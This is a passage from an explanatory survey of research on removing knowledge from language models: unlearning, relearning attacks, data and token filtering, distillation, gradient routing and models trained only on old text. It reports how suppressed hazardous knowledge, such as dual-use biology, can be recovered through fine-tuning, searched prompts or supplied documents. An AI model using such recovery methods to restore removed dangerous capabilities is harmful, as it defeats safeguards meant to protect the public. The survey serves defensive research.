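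They make a similar objection to tests that search for a prompt to restore removed knowledge. In one such test, a 100-token prompt restored about 55% accuracy on nearly 1,300 questions. Such a prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, which by their estimate is enough to encode the answers. This doesn't show that the prompt did encode them, since the search used fewer than ten questions. But in their own experiment, a prompt found with the help of a model that knew all the answers raised a different model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

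Such patterns probably inflated some of Deeb and Roger's results. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) found that the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions for which relearning raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the rest. However, relearning also recovered the dates of events, which can't be guessed from the length of the options. Deeb and Roger's main finding therefore seems sound, but its size is less certain for the datasets on which they report no control with a never-trained model.

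A low recovery rate doesn't prove that removal succeeded, although a high one can show that it failed. Deeb and Roger warn that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others.

### Why suppression is easier to learn than erasure

An unlearning loss rewards any change that makes the unwanted text less probable, even if the network keeps the fact. Sondej and Yang give the example "The capital of France is Paris". A network can make "Paris" less probable by forgetting this fact, but also by forgetting what "capital" means or that an answer should follow "is".

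Using gradient-based training to remove a fact tends to also change features that the fact shares with others. The change to a weight matrix is the product of its inputs and the error signal coming back, and most of those inputs are similar for many different sentences. Sondej and Yang compared the weight changes for different facts. By their measure, unlearning the capital of France also unlearns the capital of Spain 84% as strongly. Training on almost any text about a similar subject easily repairs the shared features. The fact then becomes available again, because unlearning hardly changed the fact itself.

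To test this explanation, Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times and followed each run with the same relearning test. They recorded the accuracy on the forget set when the loss on other text had risen by 0.1%. Relearning did not raise accuracy above that level, but it usually reversed any further drop that came after that point. Deeb and Roger had allowed far more damage than a 0.1% rise in loss.

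Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, finds the most common patterns in the incoming numbers and error signals and removes them before calculating each weight change, which leaves mainly what is specific to the fact. Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit also separates widely shared components from rarely used ones, but it deletes the rare ones directly. After relearning, CIR had reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the best earlier method on the biology questions and 30 times as much on the cybersecurity questions. These multiples are large because the earlier methods had almost no effect. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the best earlier method can have lowered it by at most 1.25 points on biology.

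Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, describe the same weakness mathematically. They split a network's representations into components, ordered by how much they vary across the forget set. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and ordinary unlearning mostly changes those. In a simplified model of training, the share of a change that relearning reverses is about

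1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the component's variance, T is the amount of relearning and c is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change in a dominant component, it has reversed only about 2% in one with a hundredth of the variance.

Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant components from the unlearning loss, which directs the changes towards the minor components. The table shows accuracy on Deeb and Roger's test, which again has four options per question. The basic method disrupts the outputs of the network's MLPs.

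| | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, without unlearning or relearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Basic method, after relearning | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| With CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| With CIR and minor components | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

Relearning recovered little after the combined method was used, and accuracy on general exam questions fell by at most about one point, from 65.1%. This is a large improvement on the methods of 2024, but it doesn't prove erasure, for the reason Deeb and Roger give. Xiao and colleagues also did not test whether the facts could be recovered by prompts designed to get around safety training or by rounding the weights to fewer bits.

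How a fact connects to others also affects what happens to it. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2026) linked entities that appear together in the Harry Potter books, and did the same for Wikipedia articles on US senators. They scored each prompt by the entities it names, counting each mention as 0.85^k, where k is the number of links to the nearest central figure. A prompt that names several well-connected entities therefore gets a high score. Before unlearning, models answered high-scoring prompts correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51.

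One of the study's two unlearning methods trains the model to continue the prompts with generic text. It weakened this correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33, so well-connected facts were still more likely to leak. The other method combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on other text, and it reversed the correlation, to between −0.14 and −0.25. Shah and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent does the most damage to the best-connected facts because it repeatedly changes the weights that many of the unwanted facts share.

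They also rewrote low-scoring prompts to name more entities while asking the same question. This raised correct answers from 11% to 69% after the first method but lowered them from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. The extra names may have been useful hints, which could explain the rise but not the fall, so the fall makes the proposed explanation more plausible. But the study did not test relearning, which may restore the very facts that gradient ascent disrupted in this way.

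### Removing knowledge as well as data

Matching a retrained model is the right goal for someone who wants a company to stop using their data, but it may not be enough for a developer who wants a model without some dangerous knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) use "untraining" for removing the influence of a particular set of data and "unlearning" for removing a concept or behaviour. They class the news articles and TOFU as closer to untraining, and WMDP as unlearning.

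The two goals coincide for a random phone number that occurs in only one document, because a retrained model could only guess it. They conflict when the information can be derived from other documents. A model that matched the retrained one perfectly would still get nearly half the original score on the news questions. Lowering that score further would require removing knowledge that the model had also gained from documents nobody asked to delete.

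Removing a concept also tends to damage related knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou measured how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of a model's loss to its weights on different kinds of text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unlearning method RMU changed this sensitivity by 7.05% on the hazardous text it targeted, 6.04% on harmless text from the same fields, and 0.24% on general text. Testing only on general text would have missed nearly all of this side effect. Three other methods changed the sensitivity by less than 1% on all three kinds of text. These measurements show where a method changed the model, but not whether it removed the knowledge.

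An unlearned fact can also survive in another form, such as a translation. By Sondej and Yang's measure, unlearning the English sentence about Paris affects the Spanish version 48% as strongly as the English one, but the Portuguese version only 4% as strongly. Their experiments covered 347 facts, and they estimate that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require removing orders of magnitude more. They also doubt that the current form of CIR would work on tendencies such as deceptiveness, because CIR treats whatever is common to many texts as harmless, and the representations behind a tendency may themselves be common.

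Skills are hard to remove, and it is also hard to test whether they have been removed. Deeb and Roger's design needs facts that can't be inferred from one another, and nobody can divide the ability to program into such facts. If a model relearned programming from a few examples, the skill might have remained in its weights, or the model might have learned it again from what the examples have in common.

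## Leaving information out or isolating it during training

Nobody can yet prove that unlearning has removed a fact, let alone a skill, from a finished model. Developers have other options if they decide before training what a model should not learn. The simplest is data filtering, which means deleting documents on a topic from the training data. The model then cannot memorise those documents, although it may still infer some of the information from the rest of the data.

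### Deleting documents on dual-use biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of the models, they left out documents on dual-use biology, knowledge that serves medicine but could also help someone build a biological weapon. They trained every model on 550 billion tokens, and the last 50 billion contained a larger share of specialist and high-quality text.

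The filter used a list of key terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the topic. A program flagged any training document that contained two or more of these terms, or 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training. The "strong" filter deleted every flagged document. For the last 50 billion tokens, the team also tried having a small classifier review the flagged documents. This reduced the share deleted from 9.36% to 4.96%, so nearly half of what the strong filter deleted at that stage was probably harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

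The team tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP. Always picking the longest of the four options gets 46% of these questions right, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second version of the test, in which the model scored each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but not as badly as models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, scrambles the internal representations of unwanted text. Filtering caused no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

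O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the 24,453 documents for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The Wikipedia text didn't teach the missing biology, so the models treated with circuit breaking must still have held it, while the filtered models had little to recover.

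The resistance to the biology documents needs another explanation, because those documents did contain the missing knowledge. Each appeared only twice, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's networks needed 100 to 1,000 appearances to store facts efficiently. An attacker with more documents, or more passes over them, could presumably teach a filtered model the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many. They expect good training documents to be harder to obtain than more training steps, and cite a cost of more than $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and tests.

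### What a filter leaves in place

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a certain biology paper. Filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Models treated with circuit breaking often failed even with the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract at once.

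This is a serious limit for a model that can search the web. The filter removed facts, but the model can still read them in an abstract, because that takes only general language skill, which developers want to keep. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can search for the information may not need the model's help to find it. A company that keeps its model private could even benefit from the model's ability to use documents it is given, by storing sensitive ones in a separate database that only approved users can access.

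Filtering has worked less well against tendencies such as rudeness. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on data with less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because only a few documents contain it, while a model can learn a tendency from many kinds of text. This explanation is plausible and fits the distinction between independent and derivable information, since a model can construct an insult from ordinary words much more easily than it can work out the result of a particular laboratory experiment.

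The team also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information. They had a language model rewrite the biology documents to include errors, then added these versions to the last stage of training. This often raised scores on the biology questions. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with biological terms to guess better.

### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents is a crude method. If an article about genetically modified crops contains one sentence about vaccines, a filter for medical content has to delete the whole article or keep the sentence. Models can learn even from short passages. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English pages that occasionally quoted a few words of French, and the model learned some basic French from those quotations.

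Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recount this case and test a finer filter. They tried to keep models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine without making them worse at biology. A small classifier labelled every token in the training text as medical or not. In one version, called loss masking, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, the model was not trained to predict them either, and a placeholder replaced them in the input.

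Removal had by far the largest effect. The 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Models trained with either filter scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. When asked about health, the models often produced fluent nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

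Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical text until they predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. The table shows how much text this took at 1.8 billion parameters, both for these models and for one that had learned medicine and then gone through RMU.

| Method | Medical text needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
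| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 |

Document filtering looks much weaker here than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, where it outperformed safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten. The two studies used different model sizes, safeguards and topics. Medicine is far broader than dual-use biology, so a document filter can miss more stray sentences about it.

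Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, a model with medical text removed from its training data refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. They suggest that it could recognise medical questions without knowing medicine because it only had to distinguish unfamiliar words from familiar ones. The filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar.

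### How many copies a filter can miss

Even a small rate of labelling errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting anything that looks remotely medical, but this also removes useful text and worsens the model's other predictions.

A filter is more dependable for a private detail than for a well-known fact, because it is likely to miss more passages when a fact is stated often. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the passages that state a fact, and its errors are independent. If only ten passages state the fact, the filter has about a 90% chance of catching them all. If 10,000 passages state it, the filter will miss about 100, which may be enough for a network to store the fact.

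Rathi and Radford found that both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that the trend could reverse if much more capable models can learn a skill from a handful of examples that the filter misses, or from examples in a prompt. The Hubble results make this concern more plausible, since larger models memorised passages after fewer copies than smaller ones did.

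### Copying a model without its hidden knowledge

Filtering comes too late for a model that has already trained on the unwanted text, and it requires someone to label the whole dataset. Distillation avoids both problems. It trains one network, the student, to give the same probabilities as another, the teacher. At each position in a text, the student's loss is

L = Σ p_teacher(y) log₂ [p_teacher(y) / p_student(y)]

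where the sum runs over every possible next token y. This is the number of extra bits the student would need, on average, to encode tokens drawn from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives two tokens 50% each and the student gives them 75% and 25%, the loss is about 0.21 bits.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, began with an experiment that casts doubt on the usual goal of unlearning, which is to match a model retrained without the unwanted data. They trained one 100-million-parameter network on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual network until its output almost exactly matched that of the English-only network on text in both languages. By the usual standard it had unlearned Korean almost perfectly, but when they trained it on Korean again, it learned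 the language far faster than the English-only network did. A third network, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. The results were similar for networks that could add and subtract but were supposed to have lost multiplication and division.

A network can therefore behave like a model retrained without the data and still contain the information it was meant to forget, as Reisizadeh and colleagues' theorem allows. A student distilled from this network can't inherit the hidden information if it starts from random weights, because it receives only the teacher's output. By the data processing inequality, the student can learn no more about a secret than the teacher's output and the distillation text reveal.

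In practice, a developer doesn't have a retrained model to copy, so Lee and colleagues made a teacher by suppressing the unwanted skill in an existing model. They used gradient difference, RMU or a method that evens out the probabilities on unwanted text, then trained a new student to copy the teacher. Suppression needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training data, and the student could use unlabelled text. The students relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a network trained on perfectly filtered data.

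Poor suppression carries over to the student. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher treated with RMU solved 62% of the addition and subtraction problems and 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems. The method that evens out probabilities did better on both, leaving the teacher able to solve 80% of the former and 1.3% of the latter. Students of the RMU teacher were also less resistant to relearning. Any fact that still appears in some of the teacher's outputs, such as an agent's written reasoning, could also pass to the student.

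Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training a model anew. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost by damaging the suppressed network instead of discarding it. If θ is the list of its weights and N a list of random numbers, the student starts from

θ_start = (1 − α)θ + αβN

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a small random amount. The student then trains on the teacher's outputs until it regains the wanted skills. A higher α removes more of the hidden knowledge but makes this training longer. At the strongest settings, the method produced a network as resistant as one trained on filtered data, using 60–80% as much compute.

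The saving is less certain for real models. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, with α = 0.25 and no added noise, the method slowed relearning of the WMDP material but lowered the model's score on general exam questions by 4.88%. Several other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training. Companies already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so they could suppress unwanted knowledge beforehand at little extra cost.

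### Steering information into weights that someone can delete

A third approach lets the network train on the unwanted information but controls where it goes. In gradient routing, an engineer reserves some of the weights, θ_r, and shares the rest, θ_s, among all the data. When a token belongs to the unwanted topic, training changes only the reserved weights:

Δθ_r = −η ∂L/∂θ_r

Δθ_s = 0

Here η is the step size and L is the loss. After training, the engineer sets θ_r to zero and doesn't have to search the network for the unwanted information.

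Gradient routing may also tolerate labelling errors better than filtering does. A document that a filter misses is used to train the whole network. With gradient routing, the reserved weights may already predict much of such a document, in which case its loss is small and the shared weights change little. Rathi and Radford, citing proposals from 2024 and 2025, say the method offers this tolerance in principle. They suggest it as an alternative to filtering but did not test it. Gradient routing would also give a developer two models from one training run, a complete one for approved users and a reduced one for everyone else.

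Memorisation sinks, another proposal from 2025, apply the idea to single documents. Each document switches on the neurons that all documents share, plus its own small selection, which is the same every time the document appears. The shared neurons keep changing as the network trains on other text, so they tend to lose the document's details between appearances, while the document's own neurons keep them. After training, the engineer switches off all the document-specific neurons.

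Near-copies would be a problem for this design. If every altered copy of a song counts as a new document, each copy uses different neurons, and the shared neurons can learn the copies' common wording as a pattern. Liu and colleagues' experiments with damaged copies show how well a network can learn such wording. Neither design stops a network from using its shared weights to derive information. A network could keep every multiplication problem in its reserved weights and still be able to multiply by repeated addition using the shared ones.

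### Naming a city from its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether a model can infer a fact that no training document states. The researchers gave five cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of their distance and direction from known cities, such as that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. They added noise to the distances and left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres of the renamed one. They then asked the model which city each name stood for, without showing it any of the statements or letting it write out its reasoning.

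The model named the correct city 56% of the time, averaged across the five cities. City 50337 was Paris, and the model could also answer questions about its country and typical food. During training, it had combined the distances with geography it had already learned. When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance, so the trained model probably hadn't worked out the answer only when asked.

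A person with a globe could quickly work out the city from its exact distances to just three well-chosen places. The model had 5,045 statements about each city, which shows how far it was from an ideal reasoner.

It also failed at many harder inferences. After training on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, it could usually write a simple rule such as x + 14, but it struggled with rules that both multiplied and added. When the data came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, it identified the pair better than chance but still poorly. After learning two functions separately, it was only slightly better than a baseline at applying one after the other.

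GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers used to compare them. But the researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to reconstruct dangerous knowledge this way, because real inferences are more complex and real clues are scattered among many irrelevant documents. That was reasonable for models that had to answer immediately, but current models can write out long chains of reasoning, so they could recall scattered facts one at a time and combine them. The 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to what current models can infer.

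### Models that have read only old books

Some researchers now omit far more than one topic by training models only on text written before a certain date. These models should know nothing of later events, which mostly can't be inferred from earlier text, but they might rediscover later ideas that follow from earlier ones. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to ignore what it learned about later years is not a reliable substitute.

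Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained talkie, one of the largest such models at 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They measured how many bits per character it needed to encode short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. It needed more for events after the cutoff, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, after which the figure levelled off.

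Filtering the training text by date let later material through, even though a date seems a much simpler criterion than a topic. Old books can contain modern introductions and footnotes, catalogues can give the wrong date, and modern software for reading scanned pages has sometimes added modern facts to the text. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to find anachronisms, but an earlier version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

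Other models show similarly gradual cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests its model and others on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, which become harder to predict from shortly before or after each model's cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tests a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840 on chronicles that later historians compiled. The model's predictions begin to worsen before 1840, because most of its training material on the Qing dynasty comes from court chronicles that end in 1820, and scholars compiled those of the next reign only in 1856. A cutoff date therefore also removes much of what people later wrote about the years before it.

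Levine and colleagues also tested whether talkie could learn something newer than its training data. They showed vintage models a few programs in Python, which dates from 1991, and gave them 100 attempts at each new programming problem. The models solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. It relied on examples in the prompt when it succeeded, much as the filtered biology models relied on abstracts. Vintage models did far worse than models trained on the modern web, but they improved slowly with size.

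### The 1911 test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a harder test: training a model on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can arrive at general relativity. Einstein did so in 1915, so the theory was derivable in at least one sense. If a model passed, developers could not rely on deleting every document that states an idea to keep that idea out of a model.

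*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a summary of an article in *Nature*, reports that early attempts fall well short. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. When prompted with the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model didn't develop it, and most of its other answers only imitated the language of old physics.

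An ideal reasoner could work out the law of gravity from tables of planetary positions. In another experiment from the same summary, Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law. The model came up with a different law for each system, all of them wrong. Deleting every mention of Newton's law would have been enough to keep that model from learning it, even with the planetary data left in.

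Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that such failures are structural. Einstein had too few observations to find general relativity by generalising from data, Zahavy writes, so compression can't explain the discovery. Zahavy thinks it required a leap to new axioms that a language model can't make, although a model could plausibly prove what follows from them.

A shortage of data doesn't by itself rule out compression. A few observations can be enough if they distinguish the right law from its rivals, as Mercury's orbit did for general relativity. The difficulty is finding that law among all the possible ones, and on this point Zahavy's case rests on what models could do in January 2026. In May, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress, though it built on ideas already in the mathematical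 literature.

The historical models are also much weaker than the systems behind such results. Levine and colleagues estimate they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. An early cutoff leaves less text than that, so a model might fail the 1911 test because it is weak rather than because the idea is hard to derive. A success would be in doubt if modern text had leaked into the training data, because a single modern footnote on Einstein could give the answer away.

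### When leaving information out is enough

If a filter removes every copy of a piece of independent information, such as a random phone number, even an ideal predictor can't recover it without looking it up in a database. Better models make a difference only if the filter misses copies.

If a model could infer the removed information from the remaining data, the developer has to judge how much it could work out, and that judgement can become outdated. Much of the dual-use biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed consists of experimental results, which are hard to guess from a textbook. But some results follow from general principles, and a model that reasons better about molecules will be able to derive more of them. Multiple-choice recall tests would miss this, because they don't give the model time to work anything out.

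A stronger test would let the filtered model reason at length, without access to the deleted documents, and compare its answers with those of an unfiltered model. The developer would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models, because a filter that kept knowledge out of a 2025 model might not keep it out of a more capable one trained on the same filtered data.
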